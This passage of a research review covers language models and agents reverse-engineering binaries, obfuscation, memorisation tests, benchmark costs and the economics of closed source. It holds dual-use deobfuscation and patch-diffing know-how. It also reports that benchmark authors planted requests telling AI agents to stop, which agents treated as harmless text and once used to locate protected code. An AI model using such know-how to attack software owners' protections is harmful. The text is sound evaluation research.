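Without tools, the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored 2.3 and 1.7 points higher with pseudocode than with disassembly. The frontier models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored only 0.1 and 0.7 points higher. This fits Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues' results, in which stronger models depended less on the higher-level form. There is at least one exception. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that did as well as the best people, did significantly worse on the second program when it had only disassembly.

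The evidence is limited because it comes from only two programs, both with public source code. The frontier models also ran without extended reasoning, which probably put disassembly at a disadvantage, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed many tokens to read machine code in Chacón Sartori's experiment. Most importantly, a model with no tools can't look up a reference or concentrate on a few functions, so its results may not apply to an agent that has a disassembler but no decompiler.

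Doria and colleagues also tried the opposite change, keeping the agent the same but making the decompile tool return the original source code, as a perfect decompiler would. Averaged over all nine models, scores rose by 0.80 and 0.58 points. The three strongest agents scored about the same as before but read less of the program. On the second program, the share of functions they opened fell from 73% to 33%. They had little room to improve on the first program, where they were already close to full marks, but the results suggest that for strong agents a better decompiler may mainly reduce how much they need to read.

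Researchers could easily run the missing experiment with the same menu of 61 operations by removing the decompile operation and keeping the disassembler. It would take more care with a command line like the one in SRE-Bench, because they would have to disable the decompilers in both Ghidra and angr and check that the agent hadn't written a simple one of its own.

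## Whether a model reads a program or recognises it

A model can explain a program correctly without working it out from the instructions. Suppose `fits` came from a public networking library. A model could read `setle` and find that the function accepts −1. This is *analysis*, which means deriving behaviour from the instructions. Or the model could notice the text "message too long", remember the library, and repeat what it learned about the length check in training. This is *recognition*, which means identifying a known program or algorithm from a clue such as a name, string or constant, and relying on prior knowledge of it.

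Recognition is often sensible because much of a statically linked program is public library code, and an analyst gains little by working out its behaviour again. Kohli and colleagues describe a system by Gagnon and colleagues that recovers source code this way. It searches a collection of existing code for functions with the same strings, constants, calls and names, and a model checks and ranks the candidates. A confident match then helps identify the functions connected to it.

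A model that relies on recognition can miss differences between a program and the one it resembles. If a company had changed `unsigned int` to `int` in its copy of the library, a model working from memory would wrongly report that `fits` rejects −1. Spence and colleagues built such traps into SRE-Bench, whose firmware uses a cipher that looks like a well-known one but works differently.

Recognition also makes test scores harder to interpret, because a model may have learned the source of a test program but can't have learned the source of a proprietary program that was never published. Spence and colleagues argue that even vague familiarity with a program distorts a reverse-engineering test. A program's purpose indicates what to look for, and working that out is a large part of reverse engineering.

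### Three compressors

Spence and colleagues tested this with three file compressors. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had to work out each program's format from eight builds, covering every combination of optimisation, linking and symbol stripping. One program was private and had about 1,100 lines, another was the public compressor gzip with about 200 lines changed, and the third, RevCompress, was private and much larger.

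| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol, builds solved | Cost per build | GPT-5.5, builds solved | Cost per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, private | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
| Modified gzip | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
| Large, private | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

The models took about 11 minutes or less per build on the first two programs and over an hour and a half on RevCompress. The two models performed differently only on the program that was both large and unfamiliar. A benchmark of small private programs or well-known public code could therefore make both look perfect.

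The test shows less clearly how much recognition helped with gzip. SRE-Bench's private compressors combine six modified compression algorithms with a custom error-correction scheme, so RevCompress would probably be harder than gzip even for someone who had seen neither. To isolate the effect of familiarity, the researchers would have needed a public program as complex as RevCompress. The results from eight builds of one program are also not independent of each other.

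### What function names are worth

A descriptive name can help a model even with a program it has never seen. While developing SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues accidentally left the internal name of a hidden behaviour in one binary. An agent found its trigger by searching the strings, so the researchers removed the name and added a check for similar leaks.

The four weakest models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2) scored 50% to 71% lower on builds stripped of symbols than on builds with them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 10% to 15% lower. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both, averaging 5.39 out of six with symbols and 5.36 without.

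Spence and colleagues take these results as a sign that current agents rely more on names than on reasoning about instructions. That may be true of the weakest models, but it doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in their public test. However, GPT-6 Astra's comparison leaves out the games, where it had no graded runs.

Names matter less when a tool has already picked out the function to translate. Kohli and colleagues found that stripping barely affected the better source-recovery methods, including Agent4Decompile and SK2Decompile. Those methods receive one function at a time, whereas an agent given a whole program must first find the right function, and names can help it do that. This may explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed.

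In some cases, a name may even make the answer worse. Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, trained models to turn Ghidra's pseudocode into C. They tested them on 1,000 real functions from each version of an ExeBench test set, with and without symbols. This table shows the share that passed the tests after one attempt:

| System | Unoptimised, with symbols | Unoptimised, stripped | `-O2`, with symbols | `-O2`, stripped |
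|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaf, 22 billion parameters | 61.3% | 68.1% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Decaf, 6.7 billion | 51.8% | 54.9% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Decaf, 1.3 billion | 43.0% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| LLM4Decompile | 45.9% | 30.2% | 38.8% | 24.0% |
| Ghidra with added declarations | 81.5% | 83.1% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

The largest Decaf model did better without function names. Shypula and colleagues suggest that it may rely on a function's name and make less use of the code. Given the name `fits`, for example, it might write the usual length check instead of the one in the binary.

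That explanation is still a conjecture. The smaller Decaf models show no consistent pattern, and LLM4Decompile did much worse on stripped code, possibly because it was trained on unstripped binaries. Ghidra, which doesn't infer a function's behaviour from its name, also scored one to two points higher on the stripped functions, so names probably don't account for the whole gap.

### Remembered answers

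Liu and colleagues note that researchers test most model-based decompilers on the same few public collections, so the worry that models saw the test programs in training applies widely. One of these collections, ExeBench, is older than the training cutoff of every model that Kohli and colleagues used. *HELIOS* (2026), which gives a model extra information about a function's structure, acknowledges that its test programs may have been in the training data. Its tests on several processors are a partial check, since memorised code should help less there. None of this evidence shows how often models had memorised the answers.

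Benkraouda and colleagues tested directly for memorisation. They gave models only the written descriptions of security-competition puzzles, without the binaries, and asked for the secret strings. On the 27 puzzles from picoCTF, the easier of their two collections, Claude Opus 4.7 produced two strings exactly (7.4%) and matched at least four consecutive characters in 25.9%. GPT-5 also partially matched 25.9% and GPT-5.3 Codex 18.5%, but neither produced a complete string. On NYU-CTF, no model produced a complete string, and partial matches reached at most 3.3%.

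The two exact answers are strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole secret string. Partial matches are weaker evidence, since these strings often contain words related to the puzzle.

The researchers then took the puzzles that each of the three models had solved and either renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions. The binaries stayed the same. On picoCTF, the models still solved at least 95% of them. This table shows the results on NYU-CTF:

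| Model | Solved again after renaming | Solved again after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 75% |

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on surface clues but also do real analysis. The drops may overstate the reliance on surface clues, because each model had only one attempt per puzzle and some successes would probably not have been repeated even on an unchanged puzzle. The drops were also larger on NYU-CTF, where the models recalled almost nothing. If memorisation alone explained the drops, they should have been smaller there.

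A model that solves a puzzle again under a new title hasn't necessarily analysed the program. The binary still contains the same strings and constants, and the model may have recognised the program from those.

### Scrambling the evidence

Asjad (2026) ran a more controlled test in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. In an earlier pilot, a model rewriting Ghidra's pseudocode had named the parameter of a recursive Fibonacci function `n`. Textbooks usually use that name, so the model might have worked it out or remembered it. To distinguish between the two, Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite functions normally, then again with Ghidra's placeholder names scrambled.

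Take a loop that adds up the numbers in an array. Ghidra might print it like this:

```c
for (iVar1 = 0; iVar1 < param_2; iVar1 = iVar1 + 1)
    local_c = local_c + param_1[iVar1];
```

Scrambling replaces every occurrence of a name with one drawn at random from the same function, which might give:

```c
for (param_1 = 0; local_c < iVar1; param_2 = local_c + 1)
    iVar1 = param_1 + local_c[param_2];
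```

The scrambled version no longer shows which values are the same, so a reader can't follow them through the loop. If the model still produces equally good names, it probably wasn't using that information.

Asjad tested models on 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones, which were written after the analysis plan was fixed and were kept unpublished so that the models couldn't have memorised them. The score measured how close each recovered name was in meaning to the original. On the new functions, names chosen by chance scored 0.237 and acceptable synonyms scored 0.435. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.309, so its names recovered some information, but much less than acceptable synonyms would.

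Scrambling the new functions changed the score by about 0.001. Asjad also swapped the placeholders consistently, which removes the type hints in names such as `iVar1` but lets a reader follow each value. None of the 12 comparisons across both sets of functions and a second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, showed a detectable effect.

The models could have guessed `total` and `i` without working from memory, because the scrambled loop still looks like one that adds up an array. A model that makes those guesses from the addition and the array access is analysing the code, even though it can't follow the individual values. Asjad acknowledges this explanation but didn't test it. A test would have to change the operations while keeping the names.

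The study was also too small to rule out a useful contribution from the scrambled information. Asjad cautiously estimated that it couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than 0.056, and Claude Sonnet 5's total advantage over chance on the new functions was only 0.072.

Asjad had registered six hypotheses in advance and confirmed none of them:

- Two remained undecided. One predicted that rewriting would improve names more in textbook functions than in new ones. The improvements were 0.144 and 0.077, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p of about 0.08). The other concerned the scrambling test, which originally used five functions from each set. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2 / 2⁵ = 0.0625, so the test could never have met its threshold of 0.05.
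- Three concerned correctness, and Asjad couldn't test them because the tool for comparing programs gave useful results on only 9% of the pairs.
- One was wrong. The improvement in readability didn't grow with compiler optimisation.

A language model judging readability rated the rewritten new functions 4.92 out of five for usefulness and Ghidra's output 1.23. Polished code therefore does little to show an analyst which names are based on evidence in the binary.

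### Whether the form of the code matters

Pseudocode might make recognition easier because it looks more like the public source code that models are trained on. For example, a decompiler can restore a division that the compiler replaced with other arithmetic to `n / 10`, as it would appear in a public repository. It may also print a string where the assembly shows only its address. But models are trained on public assembly too, and Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues suspected that exposure to ExeBench had helped GPT-4.1 with simple assembly.

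Researchers could settle this by testing a model on familiar and unfamiliar functions of equal difficulty, giving it each function as pseudocode and as assembly. If, for example, familiarity raised the success rate by 20 percentage points with pseudocode but only five with assembly, pseudocode would give more scope for recognition. None of the experiments above made that comparison. Asjad used only pseudocode, and the agents in SRE-Bench could use both forms.

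Won, Jin and colleagues (2026) compiled public programs, decompiled them and replaced the names with placeholders, and they argue in *REBENCH* that this makes memorisation unlikely. They didn't measure whether it works, and it leaves the structure of the code and many constants in place. Half the builds of the modified gzip had no symbols, and both models still solved every one of those, which is a reason for doubt. The models may have recognised gzip from what remained, or they may have found it easy to analyse.

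## Binaries built to resist analysis

Compilation already makes programs hard to read, and many developers deliberately make them harder to analyse with *obfuscation*, which changes a program's code without changing its behaviour. Companies use it to protect intellectual property, and malware authors use it to slow down investigators.

Decompilers depend on recognising patterns that compilers produce, and obfuscation breaks those patterns. A model that reads assembly might therefore do better on obfuscated code than one that reads pseudocode, depending on what the obfuscation hides.

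### What each kind of protection hides

In a packed or encrypted file, only the small loader that restores the program is readable. The nine bytes of `fits` don't appear anywhere in the file, and a lifter or decompiler can't recover what the disassembler never found, so all four forms fail. If the loader fetches its decryption key from a server, the file alone may not contain enough information to determine what the program does.

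Altered control flow leaves the instructions readable but disguises their order. *Control-flow flattening* cuts a function into pieces and puts them all inside one loop, where a variable decides which piece runs next. Flattened, `fits` might decompile to this:

```c
int state = 3;
for (;;) {
    switch (state) {
    case 3: state = (arg1 <= 64) ? 7 : 1; break;
    case 7: return true;
    case 1: return false;
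    }
}
```

*Bogus control flow* adds branches that never run. Each branch depends on an *opaque predicate*, a condition that always gives the same result but looks as if it could vary. For example, x(x − 1) is even for every whole number x, so a branch that requires it to be odd is dead code.

Pseudocode loses the most usefulness here because the decompiler's main contribution is rebuilding the program's structure. Assembly and IR also get longer, but each instruction or operation keeps its meaning.

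Protection tools can also disguise calculations, for example by replacing x + y with the equivalent (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), which for 5 and 3 gives 6 + 2 = 8. This makes the assembly, lifted code and decompiled code longer. They can also insert junk bytes that never run, so that a disassembler misidentifies where instructions start. The resulting errors carry over from the assembly into the lifted and decompiled code, but the real instructions remain intact in the binary's bytes.

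Virtualisation replaces a program's instructions with invented ones and adds a *virtual machine*, software that carries them out. The length check might become a few numbers in a table that mean "take n, take 64, compare as signed". A decompiler could translate the virtual machine perfectly without ever printing `n <= 64`, and the assembly would be no clearer. The raw bytes include the table, but a reader has to work out what each number means. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) calls it virtually impossible to analyse such a program without running it.

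Virtualised binaries are also often too long for the input limits of language models, according to *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026). The paper describes a small model that labels the main parts of a virtual machine with 99.8% accuracy. These labels help an analyst find where to look, but they don't explain the program that the virtual machine runs.

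Debugger checks interfere with testing the code rather than reading it, because the program may exit or behave differently when it detects a debugger. Spence and colleagues used a subtler version in SRE-Bench, in which the program calculates its decryption key from measurements of its surroundings. If a debugger changes those measurements, the key is wrong and the code stays encrypted. An agent that doubts an `int` in the pseudocode then can't check it with a quick run. The same problem affects agents reading assembly or lifted code.

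### The case for reading assembly

The argument for reading assembly directly is strongest when a binary's control flow has been altered, which can make many of a decompiler's heuristics useless or misleading. A model that follows the instructions one at a time doesn't need loops to have their usual structure.

In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) of Promon, a software-protection company, tested eight commercial models on obfuscated assembly. They gave each model a 15-line function disguised in three ways, first separately and then together, and rated how much expert help the model needed to recover it.

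Flattening was the easiest technique for most of the models to undo, and GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 did so without help. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet undid bogus control flow without help. GPT-4o treated the x(x − 1) condition as one that could fail, and its final answer contained the fake loop but none of the function's arithmetic. No model, without help, recovered the simple operations that the tool had replaced with longer equivalents. Every model failed when the techniques were combined.

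Flattening ruins the structure of pseudocode but gave these models relatively little trouble, which is encouraging for direct reading. The evidence is thin, though, because the test covered only one function and nobody gave the models its pseudocode for comparison. The models may also have seen an analysis of the function that the security company Quarkslab had already published. They date from early 2025, so their failure on the combination is weak evidence about current models.

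Reading assembly directly doesn't get around encryption, because encrypted code is just as unreadable in assembly. Someone first has to obtain the decrypted code, usually while the program runs, and then a decompiler can work on it as well as a disassembler can. Running virtualised code doesn't bring back the original instructions, because the processor only executes the virtual machine. The reader has to work out the virtual machine's custom instruction set from whichever form of the code is available.

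### Finding instructions among junk bytes

A model can help with junk bytes before there is any reliable assembly to read. *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (Rong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes DisasLLM, a system based on the observation that instructions decoded from the wrong starting point tend to look odd beside their neighbours. A conventional disassembler makes a first attempt, then a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B judges whether each instruction belongs. Where one doesn't, the system tries other starting points.

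DisasLLM was tested on ten open-source programs with flattened control flow and junk bytes before almost every basic block. For the first real instruction after the junk, its F1 score ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the programs. DeepDi, an earlier system based on a smaller neural network, scored 0.52 to 0.61, and angr scored 0.05 to 0.13. Over all instructions, DisasLLM and DeepDi scored almost the same, about 0.95, because most instructions are not next to junk.

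Some of DisasLLM's lead may come from its training data, which included junk bytes inserted in the same way. The model is small and more than two years old, so a current one might do better. The system doesn't handle packed programs or recover virtualised code.

Rong and colleagues gave the model in DisasLLM decoded instructions, rather than raw bytes alone, because they expected it to struggle with bytes. Their result therefore supports combining a disassembler with a model more than replacing the disassembler.

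### Restoring obfuscated pseudocode

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), by contrast, works only on pseudocode, on the grounds that analysts mostly read that. Its benchmark, BinDeObfBench, starts from 2,092 short C and C++ programs. The researchers obfuscated them with six transformations: bogus control flow, flattening, opaque predicates, instruction substitution, mixed Boolean-arithmetic (such as the disguised addition above), and splitting simple assignments into several steps. They applied these alone and in every combination, but left out virtualisation.

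They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and ReCopilot, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on other kinds of binary analysis. They also trained a model of the same size to undo obfuscation, following an earlier method, ChatDEOB. They concluded that reasoning ability and specialised training predict success better than model size does. ChatDEOB preserved meaning best on single transformations, scoring 78.2%. With all six transformations combined, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9%, ChatDEOB 58.3% and ReCopilot 54.6%.

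These scores measure how closely the restored pseudocode resembles the original in meaning, as judged by another model and by the overlap in arguments, calls and return values. Nobody ran the code. It is therefore useful to compare the scores with what the obfuscated pseudocode gets if a model leaves it alone:

| Transformation | Left alone | ChatDEOB | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus control flow | 71.0% | 72.5% | 69.4% | 70.3% |
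| Instruction substitution | 86.2% | 82.6% | 81.6% | 80.1% |
| Flattening | 68.2% | 74.0% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 73.7% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Opaque predicates | 70.0% | 80.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Split assignments | 60.8% | 85.0% | 57.4% | 57.8% |

ChatDEOB improved on the untouched code in five of the six rows, although its training examples came from the same collection of programs as the test. DeepSeek-R1 improved on the untouched code in two rows, and o1 in none. The evidence for reasoning models therefore comes mainly from the heaviest combinations and from how much the models simplified the code. On obfuscated malware, for example, DeepSeek-R1 cut a measure of reading effort by about 60%, but it had trouble preserving the meaning of disguised arithmetic.

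On flattening, the conventional tool D810 came much closer to the original wording than any of the models. It applies hand-written rules to microcode, IDA Pro's IR. Its output had an 83% textual overlap with the original pseudocode, compared with 49% for ChatDEOB and 27% for the code left obfuscated. It scored 75.2% on preserving meaning, ahead of the three models in the table but behind GPT-4o, at 78.2%. D810 couldn't process the combined transformations, and it was brittle on the malware. Here again, an IR was useful as input to a conventional tool, whose output a model could then read as pseudocode.

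### Ciphers with hidden constants

Obfuscation can also hide which algorithm a binary uses. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 challenges built from 48 encryption algorithms. In each challenge, an agent could earn 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the algorithm, extracting the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts. The hardest third of the challenges hid the tables of constants that identify many ciphers. A conventional search tool recognised 20 of the 48 algorithms before the tables were hidden and one afterwards.

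GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 64 points over the whole benchmark and finding the accepted input in 59% of challenges, counting the best of three attempts. A team of three human experts averaged 92, but on only 48 challenges, all with hidden constants, so the real gap was probably wider than 28 points. On another set of 48 with hidden constants, GPT-5.4 averaged 33 points in a single attempt, or 45 when run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

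Hiding the constants made it especially hard to identify the algorithm, and the models often guessed famous ones instead. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times. Average scores across all eight models ranged from 92 for the well-known cipher RC4 to 13 for the obscure SC2000.

Every model received both the binary and Ghidra's pseudocode, so CREBench's results don't show which form of the code works best. They also reveal little about today's strongest agents, because GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues left out professional obfuscators because the decompiled code would often be too long for a model's context window. Spence and colleagues describe the remaining obfuscation as rudimentary.

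### Large programs behind encryption

SRE-Bench has newer agents and much heavier protection. Spence and colleagues gave 16 of their private programs eight levels of protection each. All eight encrypt the program in small blocks. Five of them decrypt each block only when the program needs it, and the other three decrypt everything at the start. To isolate the effect, the researchers compared protected and unprotected versions with the same compiler settings:

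| Model | Tasks solved, unprotected (of 6) | Tasks solved, protected (of 6) | Cost per task, unprotected | Cost per task, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 times |

The other five models solved an average of 0.33 tasks or fewer on protected programs. The costs are less precise than the scores because they include runs that ended in refusals, and the figures for unprotected programs cover a wider range of compiler settings. GPT-6 Astra's results again exclude the games.

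Claude Fable 5.1 had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol on unprotected binaries, so skill at reading ordinary binaries didn't predict which model would get past protection. The level of protection also made some difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.19 tasks under the simplest scheme, which decrypts the whole program at the start, and 1.93 under two of the strictest.

Protection had a smaller effect in the internal tests, which had no safeguards or budget limits. This table shows the share of attempts that solved all six tasks, with the eight levels averaged:

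| Model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell by about a quarter here, whereas its public score had nearly halved. The looser limits may explain part of the difference, but a larger budget alone isn't enough to solve protected programs. Vals AI found that the most expensive public runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved.

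Spence and colleagues accept that the processor has to be able to read a program's code when it runs, and they designed the protection to make analysis laborious rather than impossible. They also tried adding polite requests for AI agents to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised these as harmless text in a single step, and in one version the request helped them find the protected code.

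SRE-Bench is a weaker test of virtualisation because the virtual machine in its protection runs the loader's logic, not the program itself. The network programs also contain a small virtual machine, and one of the six tasks requires understanding what it does. In the internal tests, GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks on those programs in 88% to 100% of attempts, depending on the source language. The model can evidently work out a small invented instruction set, but a commercial tool that virtualises much of a large program would be a harder test.

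### Whether the ranking changes

There is no good reason to expect encryption to change how assembly, lifted code and pseudocode rank against each other. Decrypted code is ordinary compiler output, so pseudocode should keep the advantage that Kohli and colleagues measured on optimised functions. Decryption does add substantial work before any of the three becomes useful. Virtualisation also makes all three less useful, and it makes running the program more important.

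Flattening and bogus control flow could change how the forms rank, because they remove much of what a decompiler adds. Radey and colleagues cite a test in which each technique cut LLM4Decompile's success rate by more than 70%, so models trained on ordinary code clearly do worse on obfuscated code. But the tests on assembly and on pseudocode used different functions, models and scores, so they don't show which form works better. A direct comparison would give one strong model the same flattened functions in each form and check whether the recovered code behaves correctly. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence mostly suggests that obfuscation makes every form harder to analyze. Junk bytes are the clearest reason to go back to the raw bytes.

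## How much protection withholding the source code still gives

Compilation and protection software can delay a determined reader but can't keep one out for good, so the case for withholding source code depends on cost. Thales' *AI Can Now Find Vulnerabilities in Your Binary in Minutes* (2026) gives the traditional view, from a company that sells protection software. Reverse engineering was always possible, but it took too much time and skill for most attackers to bother. Spelled out, this speed-bump argument has three premises:

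1. Outsiders pay more to understand a program from its binary than they would from its source.
2. For most of them, that cost is higher than the value of the answer.
3. The owner, who has the source, can find and fix flaws before outsiders find them.

### Whether a binary still costs more to read

Terence Eden rejects the first premise in shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026), arguing that AI tools work just as well on closed-source software because they can analyse binaries. An experiment by Doria and colleagues gives this some support. When they made the decompile tool return the original source instead of decompiled code, their three strongest agents understood the programs about equally well, though they read less of them. But both programs had fewer than 500 lines.

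On larger programs, binaries still seem harder than source code for most models. Spence and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are strong at security work on source code, yet fully solved less than a third of the SRE-Bench binaries on which they had a graded run. This comparison mixes different tasks, and a cleaner one would give the same agents the same SRE-Bench tasks with the source supplied. The source couldn't raise GPT-6 Astra's already high success rate much, but it might make each answer cheaper.

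Withholding the source code also stops protecting a program if the source gets out. Bugaev, in *Security by obscurity is dead*, cites GitHub's disclosure in May 2026 that someone had stolen about 3,800 of its internal code repositories through a malicious add-on for a code editor. Bugaev concludes that most companies' source is probably already in other people's hands. The theft shows that even a large software company can lose control of its source, but one case doesn't establish that most companies have.

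### What an answer costs

In the cost model for human analysts, an answer costs C / p on average, where C is the cost of one attempt and p is its chance of success. SRE-Bench's public runs provide both numbers for AI agents:

| Model | Cost per run, C | Fully solved, p | Cost per solved binary, C / p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $13.50 | 82.3% | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $42.50 | 31.5% | $135 |
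| Claude Fable 5.1 | $34.70 | 26.9% | $129 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.50 | 0.8% | about $65 |

The best model was also far cheaper per answer than the next two. But the last column is only right under three assumptions.

It assumes that retries are independent, so a model that fails on a binary has the same chance of success next time. In the table, DeepSeek looks cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved only two of 262 binaries and might never solve most of the rest, even with another hundred attempts. The assumption is less misleading for GPT-6 Astra, though still not exact. In the internal tests, 88% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, it would have failed four times in a row on an average of 0.05 binaries, but it did so on two.

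The figures also cover only runs that produced a graded result. If GPT-6 Astra's ungraded runs counted as failures and cost as much as the others, its cost per solved binary would rise to about $24. Retrying may not help with the binaries in those ungraded runs, which include all the game and firmware binaries.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer for free, as SRE-Bench's private grader does. Suppose instead that a run has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that someone believes, and that the mistake costs $30,000, the figures used earlier for the experienced analyst. GPT-6 Astra's cost per answer then becomes

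($13.50 + 0.1 × $30,000) / 0.823 ≈ $3,700

Almost all of this cost is the expected loss from mistakes, so a cheaper model would reduce it only slightly. The protection from withholding source code has therefore fallen most against people who can easily test their answers.

### What AI help does for people

These costs do not include the people who use the models. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 practitioners and then observed 48 of them, half novices and half experts, for over 109 hours. Of the respondents, 59% mainly gave language models decompiled code, 28% machine code and 13% an intermediate representation.

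Each of the 48 participants analysed two programs, of 427 and 461 lines, in IDA Pro, with AI help on one chosen at random. They could ask a model to summarise a function, suggest names or look for vulnerabilities, but they couldn't run the programs. The researchers scored each written report out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

With AI help, novices' scores per minute rose by about 98%, and the researchers found no statistical difference between them and the experts. Experts gained little. They spent much less time on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, but at least three times as long on two custom ones.

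The size of the novices' gain is uncertain. The paper gives their unassisted rate as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another, and their assisted rate as 0.07. A gain of 98% fits only the lower unassisted rate. The gain from 0.06 would be at most 36%, even allowing for rounding. With only 24 people in each group, finding no difference between novices and experts doesn't prove they were equal.

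AI help also misled some participants. Three reported a buffer overflow that didn't exist after a model suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. People who asked the model to look for vulnerabilities more often tended to score lower, though they may have asked because they were already stuck. Better understanding was associated with names that participants chose themselves, but not with names the model supplied. Even so, the 20 reports that described the program wrongly came equally from people with and without AI help.

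If AI help halved the hours that the less experienced analyst in the earlier example needed, without changing the chance of success, C / p would fall from $21,600 to $10,800. The company could then justify hiring that analyst for an answer worth $15,000, which it couldn't before. The experienced analyst's $8,000 would barely change. So this kind of help mainly increases the number of people who can do the work at an acceptable cost.

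The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered questions about one function at a time. Doria and colleagues' best agents later matched the top ten people on the same two programs. Basque and colleagues' conclusion that models are assistants rather than replacements is therefore out of date for programs this small.

### Whether the answer is worth the cost

Withholding the source code doesn't stop attackers from finding and exploiting flaws. Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws come from vendors that don't release their source. They also cite Google's finding that more than 48% of the *zero-days* of 2025, flaws exploited before a fix was available, targeted proprietary enterprise software.

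These figures show that withholding source doesn't keep valuable software safe. They aren't enough to tell whether closed source is more or less secure than open source, because that comparison would also need to account for how widely each is used and how attractive it is to attackers.

A defender of the second premise can reply that it is about *most* outsiders and most programs. An obscure accounting package may contain serious flaws that nobody has looked for, because nobody expected the search to be worth the effort. Cheap analysis threatens this kind of protection most. FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that scans thousands of binaries in an afternoon. At $16 each, reading a thousand programs would cost $16,000, so the search would pay for itself if just one of them turned out to be worth more than that, even if nobody knew in advance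 which one.

The scenario is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra's graded runs averaged 18 minutes and can be done in parallel. But SRE-Bench measures whether an agent understands a program, and finding an exploitable flaw takes further work.

### The owner's lead and what a patch reveals

A good argument supports the third premise. A software company can run the same models as an outsider, but it can run them on the source code, with its own tests and engineers who know the design. It may also get the models first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, reports that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including major software vendors, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

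But customers benefit from the vendor's lead only if the vendor uses it. Customers who learn of a flaw can disconnect the program, restrict what it can reach or press the vendor for a fix, and Chacón Sartori's results suggest that models may one day repair some binaries directly. FOSS Force therefore goes a little too far in arguing that organisations running proprietary binaries may learn of flaws they have no way to fix. Still, none of these options is as good as having the source, and none helps with software from a company that has closed.

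The lead also shrinks when the vendor releases a fix. Suppose the maker of the network program repairs `fits` by changing `int` to `unsigned int`, which changes one bit of the compiled function. Someone who compares the old and new files can find the changed function and work out that the old version mishandled negative lengths, without searching the whole program. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is still running the flawed version.

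Real updates are messier, because they bundle many changes and a new compiler version can alter functions whose source stayed the same. AI can help separate the relevant changes from the rest. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that hobbyists have used AI to repair game *mods*, unofficial modifications that stop working when an update changes the game. It also describes a connector that lets agents compare two versions of a binary in Ghidra.

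It is harder to establish how much time defenders lose to faster patch comparison. *Security by obscurity is dead* (2026), AI Nexus Daily's repost of Bugaev's essay, quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2025. For 32.1% of the flaws known to have been exploited, there was evidence of exploitation on or before the day the flaw received its public identification number. Faster patch comparison would have made little difference to most of those, because attackers already knew about them. It may have contributed to some of the other 67.9%, but the figure doesn't show how attackers learned of a flaw.

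The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore stronger on the direction of the change than on its size. Defenders have less time to update than they would if comparing patched and unpatched binaries were still slow manual work. Closed-source vendors' customers used to have more time than users of open-source projects, whose fixes are visible line by line, and faster comparison removes some of that extra time.

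### Reading binaries for ordinary reasons

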